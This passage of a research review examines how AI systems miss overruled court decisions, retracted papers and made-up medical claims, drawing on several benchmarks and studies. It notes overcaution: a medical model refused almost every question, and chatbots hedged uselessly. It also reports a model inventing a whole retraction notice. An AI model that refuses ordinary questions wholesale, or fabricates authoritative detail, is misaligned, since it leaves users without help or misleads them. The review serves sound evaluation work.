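| Terms of decrees | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| How long decrees last | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The items that show whether an order is still in force are near the bottom. The checklist has no item for whether the case is still open. *Gavel* counts a statement such as "The case is closed" as one of the extra facts outside the checklist, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored only 17.3 out of 100 on all such facts together.

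*Gavel* prints the Qwen agent's results for the Idaho case, an example the researchers picked at random. For the terms of the court's orders, the agent listed that the injunction was stayed pending appeal and later dissolved. It left out what the injunction had prohibited and the June 2024 decision that revived it. It found nothing on how long the orders lasted, although the answer key has five entries. Anyone relying on this list would not learn that the injunction had been in force for most of two and a half years.

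Some of the lost points may not reflect real mistakes. The agent also listed an agreement that each side would pay its own legal costs, which the evaluation marked as a hallucination because the expert's summary did not mention it. Parties who drop a case often agree to this, so the agent may well have found it in the documents.

Most models omitted material more often than they added material that the expert had not included. For 10 of the 12, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. With interim orders, an omission can leave the reader with a false belief. A summary that reports the Idaho injunction but not its dissolution may contain no false sentence, yet a reader would conclude that the injunction still binds the state.

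Models omitted more as cases got longer. For some models, this was partly because the researchers shortened cases that were too long for the model by cutting text from the end of each document, where judges usually set out their orders. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in even the longest cases whole, and its recall still fell from 63.6 in the shortest group to 47.9 in the longest.

The researchers also had models read the documents in date order, 16,000 tokens at a time, and update the checklist as they went. This raised recall by an average of 28.2 points compared with the summaries of the five best models, but it lowered precision, because models often failed to remove wrong values they had entered earlier. An entry that was correct at first, such as "injunction in force", could presumably also stay on the checklist after a later order had made it wrong.

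### Finding the overruled case

An overruling is harder to trace than a stay because it happens in a different lawsuit, sometimes decades later. For *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. They gave five models the full text of the overruling opinion, including any dissents, so that the models didn't have to search for it.

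The models first had to name the case or cases that the opinion overruled, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 73.3% of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71.2%. One model named only one of the two decisions that the Court overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Other answers named a case that the opinion merely discussed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, had overruled a case from 1925.

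In the second task, which looks easier, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true". GPT-5 gave it for 75.4% of the pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro for only 42.4%, well below its score on the first task.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were mostly "unknown" answers (131, against five "false"), while GPT-5's were mostly "false" (55, against three "unknown"). GPT-5 scored better, but its errors are more dangerous for a lawyer, because each "false" presents an overruled case as one the Court had left standing, whereas an "unknown" gives the lawyer a reason to check.

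The study does not show how often the models would call a case overruled when it is still good law. In a third task, the researchers asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered "false" every time, but they could do so just by comparing the years. A stricter test would use decisions that a court had criticised or narrowed but not overruled, which the dataset excludes.

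The length of the opinions explains only part of the difficulty. The longest has 116,455 words, which would probably exceed the 128,000-token limit that the study lists for GPT-5. But the median opinion has 17,607 words, or roughly 25,000 tokens, which is about as long as the shortest cases in *Gavel* and well within the limits of all five models. An opinion of that length may overrule a case in one sentence, surrounded by dozens of other citations.

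The age of the opinion also mattered, especially for GPT-5. It named the overruled case for 82.5% of the pairs in which the overruling came in 1954 or later, 53.9% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% of those before 1882. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so its figure is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and citation styles, which are rarer in training data. The study cannot rule out that GPT-5 did better on modern overrulings because they are widely discussed and it remembered some of them from training instead of finding them in the text.

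These results are for models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. The test's set-up may also partly explain some of the lowest scores. Qwen3-235B, then among the leaders on a general test of long-document reading, named the overruled case for only 2.1% of the pairs. That is surprisingly low when the answer is written in the text, and a problem with the required answer format, for example, could have contributed.

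### Court rank, outcomes and remands in Chinese and Korean law

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested newer models on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The models worked as agents that could look up statutes and cases and search the web. The benchmark sorts errors into 27 classes, and several concern the rank of a source or the stage of a case:

- A *hierarchy error* confuses the rank of legal sources, for example by letting a local regulation override a national statute.
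- A *jurisdiction error* assigns a case to the wrong court, such as a basic-level court when the sum at stake is too large for it.
- A *procedural-outcome error* mistakes one way of ending a case for another. Chinese courts "dismiss the action" when it has a procedural defect and "dismiss the claim" when they reject it on the substance.
- An *appeal error* gives the wrong route for challenging a decision.

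Procedural-outcome errors are like summarizing the Idaho case as a loss for the federal government, when the government had agreed to drop its lawsuit without a ruling.

Between 89.0% and 98.7% of runs contained at least one error, depending on the model and the software that ran it. A lawyer would not get wrong answers at these rates in everyday work, for two reasons. The first is how the researchers chose the questions. For questions with a fixed answer, they tried each candidate four times on each of six other models and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. These questions make up about 55% of the benchmark. The open-ended questions did not go through this filter.

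The second reason is that a run counts as hallucinated if it contains a single mistake, whether a wrong paragraph number, a poorly chosen search or a flaw in the reasoning, even if its final answer is right. On the questions with fixed answers, an average of 68% of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained an error about the law or the facts. The headline rates also combine all 27 classes, so they do not show how often agents mistook the outcome of a case.

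Zhou and colleagues found that runs that misstated a procedural step were about 2.6 times as likely as the average run to misstate a procedural consequence as well. A system that misstates where a case stands may therefore go on to misstate what follows from it.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark built from Korean court decisions, includes an example of a misread remand. Korea's Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to make it, rejected the appeals court's reasoning and sent the case back. The researchers wrote a false summary in which the Supreme Court upheld that reasoning, and A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, accepted the summary as accurate.

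This example illustrates the error but is weak evidence that models in general misunderstand remands. A.X 3.1 Light came last of the 13 models tested, with an overall score of 0.342 out of 1. A program that gave the same answer to every question would score about 0.33 if true and false statements were equally common. The model may have accepted almost every summary.

The strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.933 at judging statements with invented content but only 0.533 at judging statements that left out something important. Qwen3.5-9B missed such an omission in the same mortgage case. It accepted a summary that correctly reported the contract as void but left out the Supreme Court's rejection of the appeals court's reasoning. A lawyer relying on that summary would know the result but could unknowingly cite the rejected reasoning.

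## Retracted papers reported as valid

A scientific paper can be retracted without any change to its text. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for reliable studies of soy labelling and taste. The chatbot recommended one paper as the best match and called it peer-reviewed, but did not mention that its journal had retracted it in April 2017, more than nine years earlier.

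A *retraction* is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Journals retract papers for honest mistakes as well as for fraud, plagiarism and breaches of research ethics.

### How journals record a retraction

A retraction usually leaves a record in three places. The journal publishes a notice, often as a separate article with its own DOI (a permanent identifier). It also marks its own copy of the paper, for instance by putting "RETRACTED:" before the title or stamping the word across the page. Databases also record the retraction, including the Retraction Watch Database, which is free to use and has well over 50,000 entries.

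A reader who goes to the publisher's website will normally see a warning that a paper has been retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a breast cancer paper that a journal retracted in May 2025. Both the publisher and PubMed, an index of biomedical research, correctly marked it as retracted.

Copies of a retracted paper on preprint servers, on other websites and in readers' own files often stay unchanged after the retraction. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, describes a PDF whose only clue to the retraction is a small "Check for updates" badge beside the title. A person could click the badge and learn of the retraction, but software that extracts the text would not. An abstract copied before the retraction gives no sign of it.

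Gracia, whose tests on corrected EU laws appear earlier, also measured how many unmarked copies reach training data. He searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He found about 12,200, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The information was easy to find elsewhere. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in a separate sample that he checked.

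Publishers' labels also vary. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) lists "correction", "expression of concern" and "erratum" among the labels used besides "retracted". A paper's status can also change after retraction. When Mike Thelwall's research group checked 219 widely discussed papers with a retraction or other concern on record, they found 26 that journals had retracted and then replaced or republished, and one that a journal had reinstated.

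### Quality ratings that never mentioned a retraction

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) used these papers to test whether a model would take account of a retraction without a reminder. In September 2024, they gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 of the papers and asked it to rate each paper's quality from one star to four, on the scale that the UK uses to assess university research. They repeated each request 30 times because the model's answers vary.

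None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The model gave 73% of the papers an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after October 2023, when the model's training data ended, so the cutoff explains little.

Two other papers entered the test by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. Their average ratings were 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have rated them low because they were retracted, or because a retraction notice contains no research.

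The model did not mention the retractions in its ratings, but this does not establish whether it had information about them. Nobody had asked about retractions, so it might have only rated the abstracts even if it had that information.

In a second experiment, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since those findings might be sound. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in about two-thirds of its answers, and false in 1%.

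A retraction removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, so not all of these answers were wrong. The model was wrong at least once, when it affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species rests on a single forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about prominent health topics. Of the five claims that it doubted all ten times, three were about COVID-19.

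### Direct questions without web access

In the 2026 study described earlier, Thelwall asked three open models without web access directly about retractions, and they missed 82% to 88% of 161 retracted papers. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 25 and DeepSeek R1 19. The test was close to a best case for the models, because the papers were widely discussed and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

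The models mostly recognised the same papers. All three identified the same 14 retractions and missed the same 125. Independent guesses would have produced less than one shared identification on average. The models had evidently learned about a few well-known retractions but could not connect most of the papers to their retractions.

Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma 3 gave data fabrication and results that others could not reproduce as the reasons a journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity. The reasons in the official notice are that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and that others had questioned the reliability of its electrical data. In one false alarm, a model invented a whole retraction notice for a sound paper, including a journal, a volume number and a list of publications the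 paper had supposedly copied. A user who checked an answer by asking for the reasons could easily find such detail convincing.

### Picking retracted papers from a list

Researchers might also paste their reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers to remove. Konradin Metze and colleagues tried this with 21 chatbots in 2025, as described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Their list had 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who tops Retraction Watch's ranking of authors by number of retractions, and 50 were papers by Boldt that had not been retracted. The other 32 were by different researchers with the same surname and first initial.

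On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other Boldts. The difference suggests that the chatbots' answers were based partly on an association between Boldt and retractions, rather than on the status of each paper.

Three months later, the researchers tested seven of the chatbots on the list again. Some replies avoided a yes or no and described papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It may be better than a confident wrong answer if it leads someone to look the paper up, but anyone who has to do that anyway gains little from asking the chatbot first.

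### Tools that search before answering

A system with web access should do better because it could find the retraction notice. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. It used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five that journals had retracted shortly before the study.

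For each paper, the researchers asked five questions. They first asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles, without naming the paper. They then asked for a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. A tool passed only if it answered all five correctly, and vague wording such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. The researchers asked every question twice, and the last column of the table shows how many of each tool's 75 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

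| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Answers that changed (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

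The three tools at the bottom were made for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools rely on databases of papers that are updated too rarely. The general chatbots may also have had an advantage because they could find news reports and blog posts about a retraction, while a tool limited to scientific papers could not.

With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. In the scoring, a tool that recognised a retraction and left the paper out of its overview got the same credit as a tool that never found the paper. The researchers also asked about retraction only for retracted papers, so the test could not detect false alarms.

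MIT Technology Review ran a similar test of research tools in June 2025, using questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. None of the tools mentioned a retraction.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* put one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them and DeepSeek just one. But ChatGPT was also the best at working out which paper a question referred to. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it seldom found them, rather than because it recognised the retractions.

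### Why the same tool can pass one test and fail the next

Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, looked more closely at where the tools get their information. His first test used a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* about mentorship in science, whose retraction was widely discussed. His second used another 2020 paper, which its journal retracted in June 2021 with hardly any publicity.

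Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the mentorship paper, but summarised the obscure paper without a warning. Tay suspects that the tool relied on other papers' comments about the mentorship study. Nobody had written such comments about the obscure one. Undermind, another research tool, missed the mentorship paper's famous retraction but caught the obscure paper's, because only the obscure paper's record had "RETRACTED" in the title. OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research tools, which search the whole web, found both retractions, using a single Retraction Watch post for the obscure one.

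These tests cover only two papers, so they cannot be used to rank the tools. They show that a tool can pass because it happened to find the right text, and that a test using only famous retractions will make tools look better than they are.

Tay also found that Scite's ordinary search results labelled the mentorship paper as retracted, but Scite's AI assistant summarised it without including the label.

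Finally, Tay uploaded PDFs of a retracted paper to several systems and asked for a summary. The systems gave no warning for an unmarked copy, but they could not have detected the retraction from the PDF alone. They also gave no warning when he uploaded a copy with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. Tay notes that they often overlooked the stamp unless he asked explicitly whether the paper was retracted. This looks like a failure to apply information, as defined earlier, since the systems could identify the retraction when asked directly.

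### How many warnings would be right

An example shows how much the rarity of retractions affects a model's warnings. Suppose a user asks a model without web access about 10,000 papers, including 20 that journals have retracted. That proportion is realistic. Chauhan (2026) estimates in *Dead Science Walking* that a system citing broadly from a database such as PubMed might include about two retracted papers per thousand supporting citations.

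GPT OSS 120B, the best of the three models in Thelwall's 2026 study, recognised 18% of the retracted papers. At that rate it would catch about 4 of the 20 retracted papers here. The models raised 28 false alarms when they were given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound papers, a rate that would produce about 8 false alarms among the other 9,980 papers. So the user would receive about 12 warnings, 8 of them wrong, and about 16 retracted papers would go unnoticed.

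The figure of 8 is approximate, because the 28 false alarms come from all three models and Thelwall does not say how many each one raised. It would be right for GPT OSS if that model had raised all 28. Many of the models' replies were also missing or in the wrong format. Dividing the 28 false alarms by the 48,831 usable answers about sound papers gives about 6 false alarms in this example instead of 8, so most warnings would still be wrong.

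Thelwall does report results by model for a second run, which used the papers' full texts. GPT OSS raised 40 false alarms, Gemma 3 raised 15 and DeepSeek R1 raised none. At that rate, GPT OSS would wrongly flag about 12 of the 9,980 sound papers.

A warning that is right one time in three can still be useful, because looking up 12 papers takes little time. Missing 16 of the 20 retracted papers is the greater problem. The chatbots in Metze's study would be much harder to use. If they wrongly flagged 4.5% of sound papers, as they did with the other Boldts' papers, they would flag about 450 sound papers while catching fewer than 10 of the 20 retracted ones.

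### Adding retraction data to the index

The most direct remedy is to give the system data on which papers journals have retracted. After MIT Technology Review's test, Consensus added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In another test of the same 21 papers in August 2025, it cited five, down from 18. The improvement was large and did not require a better language model, though the test was small.

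Labenbacher and colleagues tested Consensus that same summer and still found six of their 15 papers in its overviews without a warning, though some of their tests may have come before the new data. The databases are also incomplete. Ivan Oransky, the cofounder of Retraction Watch, does not describe its database as comprehensive, because accurate entries require people to check each case by hand. OpenAlex did well in Gracia's sample, but that sample contained only papers on Retraction Watch's list whose retractions were at least two years old. The result gives little evidence of how well OpenAlex covers recent retractions or those that Retraction Watch has missed.

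A tool that has retraction data can use it to leave retracted papers out of its results, as Scopus AI does. Tay recommends this as the default. For users who need to see such papers, Tay suggests a separate mode in which ordinary software, not the language model, writes "retracted" into the citation. The software would also give the model the retraction notice so that the model could explain why the paper was retracted.

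Adding a label to the model's context may not be enough. In Gracia's test with EU laws, the larger models almost always chose the corrected version once they could see which text was the correction. But Gracia had asked them which version applied, while Tay asked for a summary and got one without a warning. A label seems to help most when the question directs the model's attention to it. If software writes the warning, the warning doesn't depend on the model noticing the label.

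### Checking the answer before the user sees it

A system can also check its sources after it has written an answer. Software would extract the DOI of every paper the answer cites, look each one up in a retraction database and add a warning where needed. The same check would work for uploaded PDFs, even those not marked as retracted, as long as the software can find the DOI. Labenbacher and colleagues favour such checks because developers cannot simply delete a retracted finding from a model that has already learned it.

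Such a check protects users only when the answer cites the retracted paper. If a model repeats a finding it learned in training and gives no source, the software has nothing to look up. The Westlaw tool described earlier similarly repeated rules from overruled cases without citing them. The check could also miss a copy of a paper with a different DOI, such as an earlier preprint.

### Predicting retractions from a paper's contents

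In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise papers that journals are likely to retract. They collected 12,192 biomedical papers from PubMed, and about a quarter of those in the training set had been retracted. They used a large model to write explanations of why each paper should or should not be retracted, then trained a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce a verdict and an explanation.

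The system uses only a paper's title, its abstract and information about the authors, their institutions and the journal, including how often other researchers cite them. Its F1 score averaged 76.2 out of 100 on five test sets, compared with 66.9 for the best alternative. Without the information about reputation, its score fell to 66.5.

Reputation therefore accounts for much of the system's advantage, and relying on it can be unfair. When Chen and colleagues compared predictions for papers on similar subjects, they detected signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46.1% of their test cases. In the most balanced remedy they tried, one model argued for the paper and another argued against it before a third decided. This reduced detected bias cases by about 30% overall but increased those involving little-known authors and institutions. It also lowered the F1 score to 73.5.

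The score would also be much worse if retracted papers were as rare in the test sets, where they made up 22% to 39% of papers, as they are in the published literature. If three papers in ten are retracted, and the system catches 76% of them and is right in 76% of its warnings, it also flags about 10% of sound papers. At those rates, among 10,000 papers with 20 retractions, it would catch about 15 of the retractions and flag about 1,000 sound papers.

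Chen and colleagues intend the system as an early warning for editors before peer review, and they advise against using it to reject papers automatically. An editor might reasonably accept many false alarms if each one leads only to a closer look. But a prediction cannot replace a database for checking whether a journal has already retracted a paper, because the abstract may be the same before and after retraction.

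General-purpose models are even less suited to judging papers from their text. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods, it answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in every journal tested. In a spot check, some of the supposed errors were trivial or did not exist.

### When a retracted paper may still be cited

Using a retracted paper is not always a mistake. Thelwall and colleagues point out that plagiarism, duplicate publication and some ethical violations do not make a finding false. For example, a journal may retract a study because the researchers did not get proper consent, even though their measurements were accurate. An AI system that described that result as disproved would also mislead its user.

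Among the retracted papers that Gracia's search matched in the training collection, the notices cited plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. They cited errors or unreliable results in 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%, and duplicated or manipulated images in 17%. These groups overlap because a notice can give several reasons. The figures suggest that the objection holds for a substantial minority of retractions, but a system that ignores all retractions will more often pass on work whose results are in doubt.

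Even when the finding is sound, the user needs to know about the retraction. Someone combining the results of many studies could count the same patients twice if one paper duplicates another. If the paper was plagiarized, the user should probably cite the original author. The most useful answer would report the retraction and the reason for it, so that the user can also decide whether to trust the finding.

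A user may also ask about a retracted paper itself. A historian studying Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which helped start a scare about vaccines and autism, needs a system that can find it. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore think research tools should exclude retracted papers or clearly flag them, while general chatbots should usually keep them available and state that they are retracted.

Many researchers who cite retracted papers seem to treat them as valid research rather than as history. Gracia found that 53% of the retracted papers in a random sample were cited a year or more after their retraction. Of 24 such citations that he could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results. These 24 citations are only examples, because the check that produced them did not meet the accuracy standard Gracia had set in advance.

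Chauhan proposes a score that allows for legitimate citations of retracted papers. It divides the number of retracted papers that an answer uses as support without a warning by the total number of supporting citations, and subtracts the result from 1. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, would score 0.95. Citing a retracted paper to discuss why the journal retracted it would not lower the score.

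The score also has weaknesses. A system could raise it by citing sound papers more often, and the score does not penalize wrongly calling a sound paper retracted.

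## The invented disease bixonimania: preprints that said they were made up

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania as an experiment. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints. They wrote in the preprints that they had made things up, but chatbots still described the disease as real.

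Osmanovic Thunström got the idea for bixonimania while teaching, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Few of her students knew where language models get their information, and she wanted an example they could follow from a loose mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. She invented a university and a lead author because she expected AI systems to give more weight to a named researcher at an institution.

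### What the preprints disclosed, and where

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that software can detect the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. The results section calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The paper describes its subjects as "fictional individuals" and ends by mentioning the disease's "fictional nature". It thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise.

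The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids 15% more pigmented. It describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and later mentions the "very made-up participants", but it never says outright that the whole paper is invented. Its title includes "an RCT with an r-BS design", a pun on "real BS". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

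Anyone who read either paper in full would probably realize that its content was made up. A system given only part of one might not, because neither abstract says that anything is invented. In the first preprint, "made up" or "fictional" appears in four of the ten sections, counting the abstract but not the end matter. In the second, "made-up" appears in three of twelve.

Splitting the text into chunks would make the disclosures even easier to miss. The first preprint claims that most patients lose their symptoms after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. The same paragraph calls the condition "made up" about 1,000 characters earlier. A system using 500-character chunks, like the one Reuter and colleagues tested on non-disclosure agreements, could retrieve the treatment claim without the disclosure.

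The abstracts contain errors that a reader who knows physics or dermatology could spot. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that covers green to red. The second mentions "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Anyone who reads the body of the papers, however, can see the statements that the work is made up.

Both web pages also had the label "This version is not peer-reviewed" above the title. Even a chatbot that missed every joke could have told its user that the evidence came from an unreviewed preprint.

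### What the chatbots said, and when

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, gives several of the answers chatbots produced in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

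| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | A blog post on the website Medium asks how many people suffer from bixonimania |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| April 26, 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| May 6, 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
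| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

The second preprint was not yet online in April, so it cannot have influenced any of that month's answers. The first was public for only the last five days of the month. Anything a chatbot said about bixonimania before April 26 must have come from the blog posts or some other early mention, not from a document that looked like a scientific paper. Osmanovic Thunström had doubted that a couple of blog posts would be enough, but she told Scientific American that the chatbots picked up the blogs as well as the preprints.

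The chatbots probably found the posts by searching the web, because their answers came within weeks and developers usually stop collecting a model's training data months before they release it. This could also explain the mistake, because hardly anyone else had used the word "bixonimania", so a search would have returned the team's own texts and nothing to contradict them.

A question about symptoms is different because it also brings up pages about real conditions. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids without naming the disease, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. That order is somewhat reassuring, but the answer could still do harm. The first preprint says doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, so a user with an eye infection might buy special glasses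 instead of getting treatment.

The preprints may have mattered more after April. They gave chatbots a trial, a treatment and a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 people, all in a format that looks citable. Osmanovic Thunström, who calls preprints academia's tabloids because "anything can end up there", was surprised by how seriously the systems took them.

Nobody can say how much the preprints added, because the team invented only one disease and had no second one that appeared only in blog posts for comparison. The team also had no version of the preprints without the jokes. The two magazines don't report how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots gave a false answer. The experiment is good evidence that a few invented texts can get into medical answers, but it does not give an error rate for any chatbot.

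Several AI systems began to give corrected answers after *Nature* published its report, but they may not have become better at reading. A search for the name now finds articles about the hoax, and a chatbot can repeat those without noticing anything odd in the preprints. A fair retest would need a new invented disease that no journalist had written about.

### The researchers who cited it

Human readers also missed that the second preprint was made up. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. Their discussion of screens cites the preprint and calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light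 exposure."

A quick look at the preprint should have raised doubts, because it describes a pink tint on the eyelids, while Banchhor and colleagues define their patients' condition as brown or dark brown patches. Their paper still appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and stayed there for 16 months.

The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the paper contained three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and that the editors had lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance. The authors disagreed with the retraction. Smithsonian magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That seems likely, but the notice does not explain how the reference got into the paper. The authors may have found it themselves, or an AI tool may have suggested it.

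Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made language models more confident in the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a false claim could plausibly gain credibility this way. A system that sensibly ranked journal articles above preprints would have preferred the *Cureus* paper, and one that looked for confirmation of the preprint would have found it there, although the paper only repeated the preprint. Either system would have had to follow the citation back to the preprint and read past the abstract to discover the problem.

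The preprint server's checks did not stop the papers either. According to its record, the server approved the first paper (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) ten days after receiving it. The second went online two days after submission. The server withdrew the second almost two years later, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" on the page that replaced it, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). A system that fetches that page today gets a clear warning in the title, but a copy saved before April 2026 lacks that warning.

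### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured how often models accept false claims and whether professional-looking text makes them more likely to do so. The University of Nebraska Medical Center and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* both report that the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, gives the figures as nine models and more than a million prompts.

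The false claims came from three collections:

- real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave, with one fabricated recommendation added to each
- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians wrote and validated.

The researchers added advice to one discharge note that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

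With basic prompts, the models accepted 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit and 46.1% of those in the discharge notes.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims across the whole study, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a much smaller model, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a model made for medical use, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes that larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so current systems may accept far fewer false claims.

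Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written". The difference in results between hospital notes and Reddit cannot establish this, because the claims were also different. According to Mount Sinai, the researchers made up the recommendations in the notes but collected existing myths from Reddit, though Dennstädt describes the two sets of claims as the same or similar.

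This difference in content could explain much of the gap. People have often debunked popular health myths online, and a model may have learned those corrections in training. It is less likely to have seen a rebuttal of advice that a researcher has just made up. The amount of surrounding text may matter too, since a discharge note has one false sentence in a page of accurate detail, while a Reddit post may contain little besides the myth.

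Another part of the study gives better evidence about wording, because it kept the claim the same and changed only the argument around it. The researchers presented each claim with ten kinds of fallacy. The models accepted a claim more often when the prompt said a senior clinician with extensive experience had confirmed it, or warned that ignoring it could have serious consequences. But when the prompt said many people supported the claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. The models may have learned to associate appeals to popularity with misinformation.

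So the models responded to claimed professional authority as well as to the claim itself. But mentioning a senior clinician is different from using the format of a hospital record, so it's still unclear how much of the 37-point gap the format caused. A more direct test would put the Reddit myths into discharge notes and rewrite the fabricated recommendations as Reddit posts.

Trusting a discharge note more than a Reddit post is also reasonable up to a point. Doctors write discharge notes about patients they have treated, and most of what the notes contain is accurate, so a careful reader would give them more weight too. A model goes wrong when it stops checking the contents. A good summary of the note about cold milk would report the recommendation and add that the advice looks wrong.

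### Preprints, conference abstracts and interim trial results

Most preliminary research is honest work that may still change, so it needs a milder caveat than the bixonimania papers did. A system that summarises such research should make clear what stage the work had reached when the researchers wrote it up.

Researchers can replace a preprint with a corrected version at any time. A conference abstract is a short summary of a talk or poster, often written before the researchers have finished their analysis. Many abstracts never become full papers, so readers have no detailed methods to check. An interim trial result comes from a study that is still collecting data.

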